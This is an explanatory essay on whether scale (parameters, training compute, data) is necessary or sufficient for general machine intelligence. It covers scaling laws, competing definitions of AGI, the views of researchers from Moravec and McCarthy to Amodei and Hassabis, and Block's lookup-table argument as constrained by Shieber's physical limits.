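# Is scale necessary or sufficient for general machine intelligence?

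## What is being scaled, and what counts as general intelligence

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are neural networks that learn to predict text. For several years developers have improved them in large part by making them bigger and training them on more text, and the results have intensified an old argument about machine intelligence. Some people hold that a network with enough computing power, data and size will reach general intelligence. Others hold or assume that no small system ever could. Both claims are hard to judge as stated, because "scale" covers several quantities, one of which can increase while another decreases, and because researchers disagree about what general intelligence would be.

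### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. These combine the input with the network's own numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the outputs. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. A model is usually called small if it has at most about 10 billion parameters, although Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* notes that the definition isn't settled.

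Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. D is the number of tokens the network processes in training.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed how to estimate it from N and D alone. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Learning from that token requires a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about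 twice as much as the forward pass. The sum is 6N operations per training token:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A finished model needs only the forward pass. Its inference compute, the work of running it, is therefore:

inference compute ≈ 2 × N per generated token

Both formulas leave out the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the context. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller count, in a network of 30 layers, each 2,880 numbers wide (about 3 billion parameters), this work equals the 2N that the formula does count at roughly 35,000 tokens of context, and exceeds it beyond that. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise finds the approximation least reliable for small models with long inputs or large vocabularies. Newer designs have reduced the omitted work considerably. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that lengthening the input 256-fold, to a million tokens, adds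 only about a quarter to the operations per generated token. Both formulas are accurate enough for comparing amounts of compute that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### A small model beside a large one

The French company Mistral AI has released models near both ends of the size range. Its *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one more than three hundred times that size. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them.

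Suppose both networks are dense, so that every parameter acts on every token. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the small model takes up 6 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. The large one takes up 2 terabytes, and its operator has to spread it over the memory of many specialised chips. The small model performs 6 billion operations to generate each token, and the large one performs 2 trillion. If both train on 20 trillion tokens, the small model needs 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP and the large one 1.2 × 10²⁶. The ratio is 333 in every case, because memory, operations per token and training compute are all proportional to N.

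File size can also fall while N stays the same. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, but usually makes the model less accurate. A compressed version of Mistral's trillion-parameter model runs on four Nvidia data-centre chips.

The real Mistral Large 4 is not dense, though. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain a set of alternative blocks (the "experts") and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Mistral AI built its Mistral Small 4 with 128 experts, 4 of them active per token, so that about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters do the work at any moment. Memory still depends on the total, since the router may call on any expert at the next token. Compute depends on the active part, and the formulas above then take active parameters for N. Mistral Large 4 activates 52 billion, which changes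 the comparison considerably:

| | Dense, 3 billion | Dense, 1 trillion | Mixture-of-experts, 1 trillion (52 billion active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File at 16 bits per parameter | 6 GB | 2 TB | 2 TB |
| Operations per generated token | 6 billion | 2 trillion | 104 billion |
| Training compute for 20 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

So the trillion-parameter model that people can download does about 17 times as much arithmetic per token as the 3-billion-parameter one, although it has 333 times as many parameters. Other very large open-weight models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, activates 32 billion of its trillion parameters, according to *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026). The largest model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) activates 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, and the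 formula gives roughly 10²⁵ FLOP for its training on 33 trillion tokens. The active count can also vary within a model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token while it reads a prompt and 16 billion while it writes. Calling a model "large" is therefore ambiguous without naming the resource, such as total parameters, active parameters or training compute.

Inference compute depends on how much a model writes as well as on its size. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. A dense 3-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens performs 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, as many as a dense trillion-parameter model that writes 300 tokens. Writing more can partly substitute for size. DeepSeek-AI found that the smaller of its two V4 models, with 13 billion active parameters, came close to the larger one on reasoning tests when it was allowed to reason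 at greater length. It still trailed on tests of knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks.

### What the scaling law predicts

Developers spend heavily on scale partly because it has such a regular effect on the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the tokens in a sample. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

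Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, so more data cannot bring a fixed-size model's loss below E + A/Nᵃ. B/Dᵇ is the penalty for limited training on limited text. All five constants are fitted to data rather than derived from theory. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these exponents, halving either penalty takes about seven times as much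 of the corresponding resource, parameters or training text.

The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, which works out at around 20 tokens per parameter. Part of the disagreement arose because, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, Kaplan's group left the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of N, while Hoffmann's group counted them. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla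 did better across a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters, so judging scale by model size alone would have led to the wrong prediction.

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers deliberately train some small models far past this ratio because small models are cheap to run once trained. The 3-billion-parameter model in the table would need only 60 billion tokens at this ratio, but it was trained on 20 trillion, more than 300 times as many.

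The exact shape of the formula is also disputed. *Skaling* (2026) tests a variant that mostly fits better, and on one full set of training runs, the variant's error in predicting larger models was about a third of the original formula's. The general pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns still holds.

The law predicts a model's loss but not its abilities. With Besiroglu and colleagues' values, and 20 trillion tokens each, the dense 3-billion-parameter model should reach a loss of about 2.09 and the dense trillion-parameter one about 1.88. These numbers are only an illustration, because they extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the law. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 12% to about 15%, but we can't tell from this whether the larger model can debug a program or prove a theorem that the smaller one cannot. *Scaling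 Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3, strongly favours scaling but concedes that the curves show how far the loss may fall, not which real-world abilities each further drop will bring. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and the essay complains that the standard language benchmarks of the day largely missed this.

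### Three ways to change ability without changing size

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Stanciuc reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, from 28% to 41%, without changing the model's size of a trillion parameters.

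Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's worked answers instead of the raw and often messy internet text that the teacher had to learn from. Developers also use distillation to merge several models. DeepSeek-AI, for example, trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single V4 model to imitate them all.

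Retrieval fetches information from an outside source, such as a search engine or a database, and adds it to the model's input while the model is running. Facts that the model can look up this way do not need to be stored in its parameters.

### General capability

General capability is the ability to do, or quickly learn, most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. This definition excludes physical skills and allows for some gaps, since every person has gaps too. It includes learning because people start most jobs unable to do them, and we don't consider them less intelligent for that. A system can meet the definition whether or not it is conscious or resembles a brain internally.

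A high score on one kind of task falls well short of general intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why we can infer intelligence from skill in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using an ability to learn that would help with many other tasks. A chess program may play well because of knowledge its programmers built in, or because it trained on an enormous number of games, and still be useless at anything else. Chollet argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system any level of skill at a chosen task. One common solution is to test a system's breadth as well as its skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a well-known framework, "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), that separates how well a system performs from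 how many kinds of task it can handle.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence by broad performance, so that an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, drawn from the psychology of human intelligence testing, and gives each a tenth of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, in 2025, scored 57%. Developers have since moved well past both models, but GPT-5's uneven results are still instructive. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

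Chollet would instead measure how efficiently a system turns experience into new skill, given what it started with. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark in this tradition, puts the test-taker into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on the square of the ratio between a human's number of actions and the machine's. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calculates. The benchmark captures only part of Chollet's idea, because the score does not account for the data and compute that went into the system beforehand.

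These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim could hold under a performance-based definition, but it did not hold under definitions based on skill acquisition or under psychometric ones like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which require the whole range of abilities. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one author did all the scoring, so the results are a poor guide to today's models. The disagreement between the definitions does not depend on the date, though, because they measure different things.

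The choice between these measures matters a great deal for questions about scale. A developer can raise a performance score by adding training text and parameters to store what the text contains. Hendrycks and colleagues' score, for example, includes general knowledge as one of its ten abilities. Chollet's measure counts the extra text against the system, as part of what it needed to acquire the skill. A small model that knew few facts but could master almost any new task from a handful of examples would lose marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but could do very well on Chollet's. It would meet the definition of general capability given above if the tasks it could learn this way included most of those that people can do.

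## The two claims and how they differ

The sufficiency claim is about one method: at some scale within reach, that method yields general capability. The necessity claim is about every system there could be: none of them is generally capable below a certain scale. Let M be the method, S the largest scale anyone can reach, and t a threshold. Then:

sufficiency: there is a scale s, no greater than S, at which M produces a generally capable system

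necessity: for every system x, if x is generally capable, then the scale of x is greater than t

People who claim that scale is sufficient or necessary for general machine intelligence seldom state the claim fully. A sufficiency claim should specify a method, a resource and a limit on that resource. The limit could be what one company can afford this decade, or what all the world's chips and text would allow. A necessity claim should specify a resource and a threshold. Without a threshold it is trivially true, because every system does some computing.

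Neither claim implies the other. Scale would be sufficient but not necessary if a language model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP (with S at least that large) turned out to be generally capable, and somebody later wrote an equally capable program that ran on a phone. Scale would be necessary but not sufficient if nothing under a trillion parameters could be generally capable, but language models stopped improving well short of general capability however large they became. The claims do constrain each other in one way. If a method succeeds at scale s, then no threshold at or above s, in the same resource, can be right.

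### What would count against each claim

A single generally capable system below the threshold would refute necessity. Failed attempts to build one can't prove necessity, since everyone may have tried the wrong designs. One success with M would prove sufficiency, but to refute it someone would have to run M competently at the limit S and still fall short of general capability. Failures at smaller scales are weaker evidence against sufficiency, because a supporter can always reply that the next increase will be enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce general intelligence, but the evidence came from the scales developers had reached by then.

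A small specialist system refutes neither claim. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Albanie (2025) points out in *Reflections on 2025* that it couldn't recognise a photograph of a chess piece. A phone can now play better chess than Deep Blue did. This shows that chess requires little computing, but the phone program isn't generally capable, so it is no counterexample to the claim that scale is necessary. It doesn't refute sufficiency either, because it isn't a failed attempt to reach general capability by scaling. A defender of necessity can also argue that breadth is what demands scale, since a system with ten thousand skills needs far more capacity than a system with one.

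An exchange from 1976 shows how hard it is to test sufficiency fairly. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford, argued that computers were about a million times too slow to match intelligent nervous systems, and that this gap was a major reason for AI's disappointing progress. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, replied seventeen days later in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as edge detection, to a million-pixel image, and human vision applies about a thousand such operations. McCarthy calculated that the computer should therefore be able to process one image fully in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several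 times that much computer time. McCarthy reasoned that if known methods lacked only speed, it should be possible to demonstrate the solution on a single picture.

This is a clever test, because a slow computer with enough memory can do anything a fast one can if someone is willing to wait. But it has two weak points. The first is memory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled needing "enormously more memory" as well as speed. The second is that nobody had the finished program. A researcher who waits two days for each result can run a working vision program, but will have great trouble developing one by trial and error.

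### Four kinds of necessity

That difficulty is the difference between scale to discover (the resources needed to find or first train a capable system) and scale to run (the size and inference compute of the finished system). A necessity claim can be about either. It can also cover every possible method or only current deep learning, which for language models mostly means a network design called the transformer. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of necessity claim. The examples below are illustrative, and their numbers are arbitrary.

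| | Scale to discover | Scale to run |
|---|---|---|
| Any possible method | Nobody can find a generally capable design without a large data centre, even if the design later runs on a laptop. | No program that runs on one gaming graphics card can be generally capable, whoever or whatever wrote it. |
| Current deep learning | The first generally capable transformer will take more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train. | No transformer with fewer than 10 billion parameters can be generally capable, however well trained. |

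The claims in the top row are much stronger, and experiments with today's models can't establish them. If every small transformer fails, the reason may be something about transformers rather than their size. Sloan (2026) makes this point in *The secret of lightness* about the scaling laws, which describe transformers and leave open how an undiscovered architecture would respond to more compute or data. Sloan expects a capable "programmatic reasoner" of about 30 billion parameters to exist eventually. Such a model would refute a necessity claim only if its abilities extended well beyond programming.

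Discovering a system takes at least as much scale as running it, since whoever finds it has to run it at least once. But the scale needed to discover a system doesn't set a minimum for running it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that discovery might take more scale because a big network contains a vast number of smaller candidate solutions, and training is likely to find a good one among them, which may need only a fraction of the network. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, likewise distinguishes what the first AGI systems need from how efficient they eventually become. AGI might eventually run on a single graphics processor even if the earliest examples were barely human-level on the world's biggest computing clusters.

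If necessity is restricted to current deep learning, the claim that scale is necessary would be true even if deep learning could never produce general intelligence. For example, if no transformer of any size could be generally capable, it would be true that every generally capable transformer has more than 10 billion parameters, because there would be none. A claim in the bottom row is therefore informative only if the method works at some scale. The top row doesn't have this problem, because people are generally capable, so at least one such kind of system exists.

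### Strong and weak scaling hypotheses

Writers on AI also distinguish a "strong" from a "weak" scaling hypothesis, but they don't all define the terms the same way. The strong form in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is roughly that once researchers have an architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, as the brain seems to use similar circuits throughout, "we can simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks). On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its tasks and data.

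This is close to the sufficiency claim, except that "ever larger" has no limit. Gwern was aware of this gap and listed ways the idea could be right in theory but useless in practice. For example, training might take more text than exists, or networks might have to grow by 100 orders of magnitude. In either case, the required scale would lie beyond S, and the sufficiency claim would be false. Gwern treats GPT-3's success as strong evidence that the requirements are much lower.

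Gwern, writing as an outsider, attributes the weak form to DeepMind as it was in 2020. On this view, researchers have to "find the right algorithms" for each of the brain's main functions, such as long-term memory and exploration, and then assemble the pieces. Even this one formulation contains two kinds of necessity. Researchers need scale to run the pieces, each of which will be very large and expensive by the standards of the time, and to discover the algorithms, because plentiful compute helps them search.

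In the philosophy-of-science manuscript *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use "weak" and "strong" differently. Their weak claim is only that a model's error on unseen test data falls as a power law of training compute. They cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times the compute cuts the error by 15% to 55%. Their strong claim is that new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls.

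They argue that the weak form is testable but not very interesting by itself. If the error stopped falling as predicted, the hypothesis would be false, but this would matter little unless lower error leads to new abilities. The strong form matters more, but they consider it unfalsifiable as it stands, because it includes no prediction of which abilities will appear or when. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues' warning that some sudden jumps in performance come from the scoring method. Suppose a model earns credit only if it gets all five digits of a sum right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 60% to 90%, its score rises from 8% to 59%, which looks like a new ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT models partial credit for arithmetic, the apparent jumps disappeared.

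Two people who both "accept the weak scaling hypothesis" may therefore agree on very little. One may mean that general intelligence requires both large models and new inventions. The other may mean only that a curve fits some data, and have no opinion about general intelligence. The two strong forms also differ. New abilities could keep appearing indefinitely without adding up to general capability, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's version could be true even if the sufficiency claim is false. Their complaint about falsifiability also applies to Gwern's version. Until supporters name a limit, no experiment can refute the claim that some larger network will eventually succeed.

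### Who holds which position

Since neither claim implies the other, there are four possible positions. The hardest to find a proponent for is that scale is both sufficient and necessary. Moravec is the obvious candidate. In his 1976 essay, he calls processing power an "essential ingredient" missing from most plans for AI, and compares AI to aviation: "With enough power anything will fly." He also observes that every animal near human intelligence has about a hundred billion neurons, which seems to suggest a threshold.

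Moravec makes the necessity claim only loosely, saying there is presumably a way to build something equivalent to a human being that is "vastly smaller and more efficient", but that evolution hasn't had the time or space to find it. Moravec also describes designing efficient programs from theory as a slow way to get the job done, which implies that it is possible. The sufficiency claim is loose too, because Moravec expected researchers to use the extra power to compare competing schemes by experiment, so progress would still depend partly on human invention. Albanie, who calls the idea the "Compute Theory of Everything", retells it more starkly and emphasizes Moravec's later remark that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. That correlation would hold even if compute only made research faster.

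Gwern's essay better fits the view that scale is sufficient but not necessary, provided "necessary" means needed to run a general intelligence. Along with the strong scaling hypothesis, Gwern writes that small models "provably exist with the same performance" as large ones, and that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists. Neither remark rules out that discovering a general intelligence requires large scale.

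Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is also close to the sufficiency claim. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei stands by his 2017 hypothesis that clever new techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot. Raw compute, the quantity of data and the length of training are all forms of scale. The others are broad, good-quality data, a training objective that keeps working at large scale, and numerical stability, which belong to the method M. Amodei gives a 90% chance of reaching "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He doesn't say that such abilities require this much scale. He calls it a puzzle that models train on trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer words, and this difference counts against the claim that every method needs trillions of tokens.

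Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that scale is necessary but has doubted that it is sufficient. He told Big Technology he was sure that developers would need "large foundation models as the key component of the final AGI systems", and he leaned towards thinking that one or two big innovations were still missing. In December 2025, according to The Hans India's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI*, he again called scaling at least a key component of AGI, and possibly the whole of it. He was predicting how people will build AGI, not claiming that every possible system would need scale.

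Hassabis's doubts also seem to have eased. In January, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and grouped him with Yann LeCun as denying that language models are a path to human-level intelligence. The grouping is misleading, because Hassabis had told Big Technology that he rejected LeCun's view that large models are a dead end. By May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he was predicting AGI in four years or sooner and was increasingly confident that the industry was on the right technical path. He changed his mind about whether scale is sufficient, which doesn't require him to change his view on whether it is necessary.

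McCarthy rejected both claims in two consecutive sentences of the 1976 memo. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could already achieve it. In his view the field lacked theory, and Moravec remembers him joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Yet McCarthy went on to write that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. These positions are consistent, because scale can be the quickest route to something without being necessary or sufficient for it.

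Byrnes (2025) defends a modern version of the same position in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", but that a different, brain-like algorithm could reach human level on roughly one gaming graphics card. That card would be enough for training as well as running, so Byrnes denies that anything like data-centre scale is necessary in either of the top-row senses. The essay states these views without arguing for them in detail, and Byrnes describes the hardware figure as a guess based on opinions about which computations the brain performs.

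| | Scale is necessary | Scale is not necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale is sufficient** | No clear holder. Moravec (May 1976) comes closest, but allows that much smaller equivalents of human beings are possible. | Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020): ever larger networks will get there, and equally good small ones exist. |
| **Scale is not sufficient** | Hassabis: scaling is at least a key component (The Hans India, December 2025), but probably needs one or two big innovations as well (Big Technology). | McCarthy (May 1976): existing computers could do it, but existing ideas might not. Byrnes (June 2025): language models won't do it, but one graphics card could. |

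### "Necessary but not sufficient"

Many people choose the lower-left cell of the grid and say that scale is necessary but not sufficient. This slogan sounds moderate, and it is so vague that people in several other cells could agree with it.

The slogan "scale is necessary but not sufficient" can express at least 24 different claims, even without specifying how much scale is needed. "Scale is necessary" can apply to any possible method or only to current deep learning, and "scale" can mean the finished system's parameters, its inference compute, or the data or training compute needed to discover it. That gives eight versions of the first half. "Not sufficient" has at least three meanings. It can mean that no amount of scale would make the method work, that some amount would but nobody can reach it, or that scale works only in combination with things developers already have, such as varied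 data and a suitable training objective.

With the last meaning, Amodei could readily accept the second half, since the list of seven things includes several that aren't scale. Hassabis's doubts were about inventions that didn't exist yet. Byrnes could accept the whole slogan for language models but would reject it for AI in general. For language models, the first half would be true only because no language model ever succeeds. Marcus's concession that scaling "may be part of the solution" is weaker than the slogan, because something can be part of a solution without being necessary.

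*The compute theory of everything*, a reply to Albanie on the blog New Savanna in January 2026, grants that we need enough compute and continues: "That's necessary, but not sufficient. LLMs are a limited architecture." The claim that compute is not sufficient is fairly clear, since it names large language models as the method and their architecture as the obstacle. The claim that compute is necessary doesn't specify how much is enough, whether it is for training or for running, or whether a better architecture would need it too. McCarthy could have accepted that claim while believing that the Stanford laboratory already had enough compute.

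A testable version would have to be more specific. One could claim, for example, that no transformer with fewer than 10 billion parameters can be generally capable, and that no transformer trained on text alone with up to 10²⁸ FLOP will be either. One counterexample would refute either claim. Someone could also accept both and still expect a different kind of program to be generally capable while running on a laptop.

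## Lookup tables and sufficiency in principle

The sufficiency claim includes a limit, S, on how much scale anyone can reach. Without that limit, a method as crude as a lookup table would be enough. A machine with unlimited memory could store a suitable reply to everything anyone might say to it. It would then talk as well as the people who wrote the replies, just by looking them up.

### Block's machine

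In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a big enough "dictionary" of responses would pass without thinking (Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block developed this point into a detailed argument against the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than average.

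Block starts with every string of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has a finite number of words and typing takes time. A very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps the "sensible" strings, in which every second sentence is a reasonable reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might imagine a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They record the sensible strings on tape, and the machine uses them like this:

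1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

It goes on this way until the hour is over. Thousands of strings may share the same opening, so the tape holds much duplicate text. Block's second version avoids this by arranging the conversations as a tree. The tree has one branch for each sentence the judge might open with, and the programmers attach a single reply to each. Below that reply is a branch for each thing the judge might say next, again with one reply, and so on. The machine keeps its place in the tree and follows the branch that matches the judge's words.

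Either machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every possible situation although only one of them was intelligent. Block denies only that processing as simple as the table's could be enough for intelligence. He doesn't require an intelligent system to work the way people do, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours.

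The argument also applies to physical behavior. If a robot's cameras and other sensors have limited precision, it can receive only finitely many sequences of sensory input in a given time. Programmers could in principle list those too, and store a suitable movement for each.

Block knew that the machine was absurdly large. He took the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, the number of strings is:

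(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree needs fewer entries because it branches only at the judge's 50 sentences, but it still needs (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim should hold in any universe, including one with room for the tapes. A single coherent example of something that has the capacity but lacks intelligence would refute it. This is a good answer to a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone could obtain capable behaviour by adding memory.

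### What unlimited storage would achieve

If general capability is defined by behaviour, as it was earlier, unlimited storage is trivially sufficient for it. The table would even appear to learn, because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. A judge could teach the machine an invented card game and then play it. If the judge explained different rules, the conversation would follow a different branch, and the machine would play by those rules instead. Unlimited storage is not sufficient under Chollet's measure, which counts built-in knowledge against a system, because the table consists entirely of built-in knowledge.

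If general capability also depends on how a system produces its behaviour, no amount of storage is sufficient by itself, because a table that covers a year of conversation works the same way as one that covers a minute. This argument does not count against scaling a method that does more than look things up.

The behavioural version also has a gap, since an enormous blank memory can't hold a conversation. Unlimited storage guarantees that some way of filling the memory would produce capable behaviour, but someone still has to find it. In Block's story, programmers who are already intelligent find it.

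### How long a table could keep talking

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calculated how long a memorizing machine could last if it had to obey the laws of physics. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, begins with a very generous assumption about storage. Every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, holds one bit. For the conversation, he takes a speaking rate of 200 words a minute and an information content of 5 bits per word, which is low because English is fairly predictable. Speech then carries 16.7 bits per second, so a conversation of t seconds can go in about 2^(16.7t) different ways. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each, then:

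t ≤ log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7

A sphere about 14 billion light-years across, filled with memory at this density, holds some 10¹⁸⁴ bits, enough for a 37-second conversation. Most of that memory is useless because signals can't travel faster than light, so the machine can't consult anything more than 37 light-seconds away in that time. Shrinking the sphere to that radius reduces the storage and shortens the conversation, so the sphere has to shrink again. The calculation soon settles at 27 seconds. This limit doesn't depend on the age of the universe, which removes what Shieber calls the "sole remaining contingent assumption".

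| Storage available | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| One bit per Planck volume, in a sphere 14 billion light-years across | 37 seconds |
| The same density, within reach of a light signal | 27 seconds |
| A limit based on surface area, within reach of a light signal | 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The third row is based on a result from quantum gravity research that the information a region can hold is limited by its surface area rather than its volume. Block had speculated that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber answers that the limit holds however finely matter can be divided.

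In a blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber says that a memorizing machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds". Only the last row fits that description, and it assumes a particular size of machine and a practical density of storage. The physical limits themselves allow 18 or 27 seconds. (Shieber's worksheet also inverts the conversion from metres to Planck lengths, which makes the 27-second figure about a quarter of a second too long.)

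Multiplying the storage by a thousand adds only about ten bits to its logarithm, or 0.6 seconds of conversation. The assumptions about language matter much more. The 27-second machine holds about 10¹³⁶ bits, which would cover nine sentences from the judge if there were 10¹⁵ possible sentences per turn, as Block assumes. At Block's pace of 100 sentences an hour, nine from each side would take around eleven minutes. But Block's count was arbitrary, and a judge can type whatever they like. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly of common words, and estimates that there are 3 × 10³⁶⁷ of them. On that count, the machine couldn't store a reply to every possible first message. The limit in seconds therefore depends on the assumptions about language, but an hour is out of reach on any of these.

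Shieber concedes that Block is right about logical possibility, but proposes adding the condition that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block objects that anyone who adds such a condition has admitted that the inner workings matter. Shieber answers that a behavioural test can check the condition, since no physically possible table could store enough responses for a long enough conversation.

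The judge must also rule out a table that covers only the questions that happen to come up, because that table could be small. Shieber does this by random sampling. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible tests would have about a 1 in 500 chance of replying sensibly in 75 of 100 randomly chosen tests, and about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of matching that success rate over 1,000 tests. This is statistical evidence rather than logical proof, but we rely on the same kind of evidence when we judge that other people can think.

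### Exponential and polynomial growth

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) uses the lookup table for a different purpose, to respond to the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that computers could never do what human mathematicians do. Aaronson supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A finite table could list every possible conversation history up to that length, with the other person's next response to each. So a program with the right behaviour exists, at least as a mathematical object, and anyone who says that no computer could pass the Turing test must be making a claim about resources.

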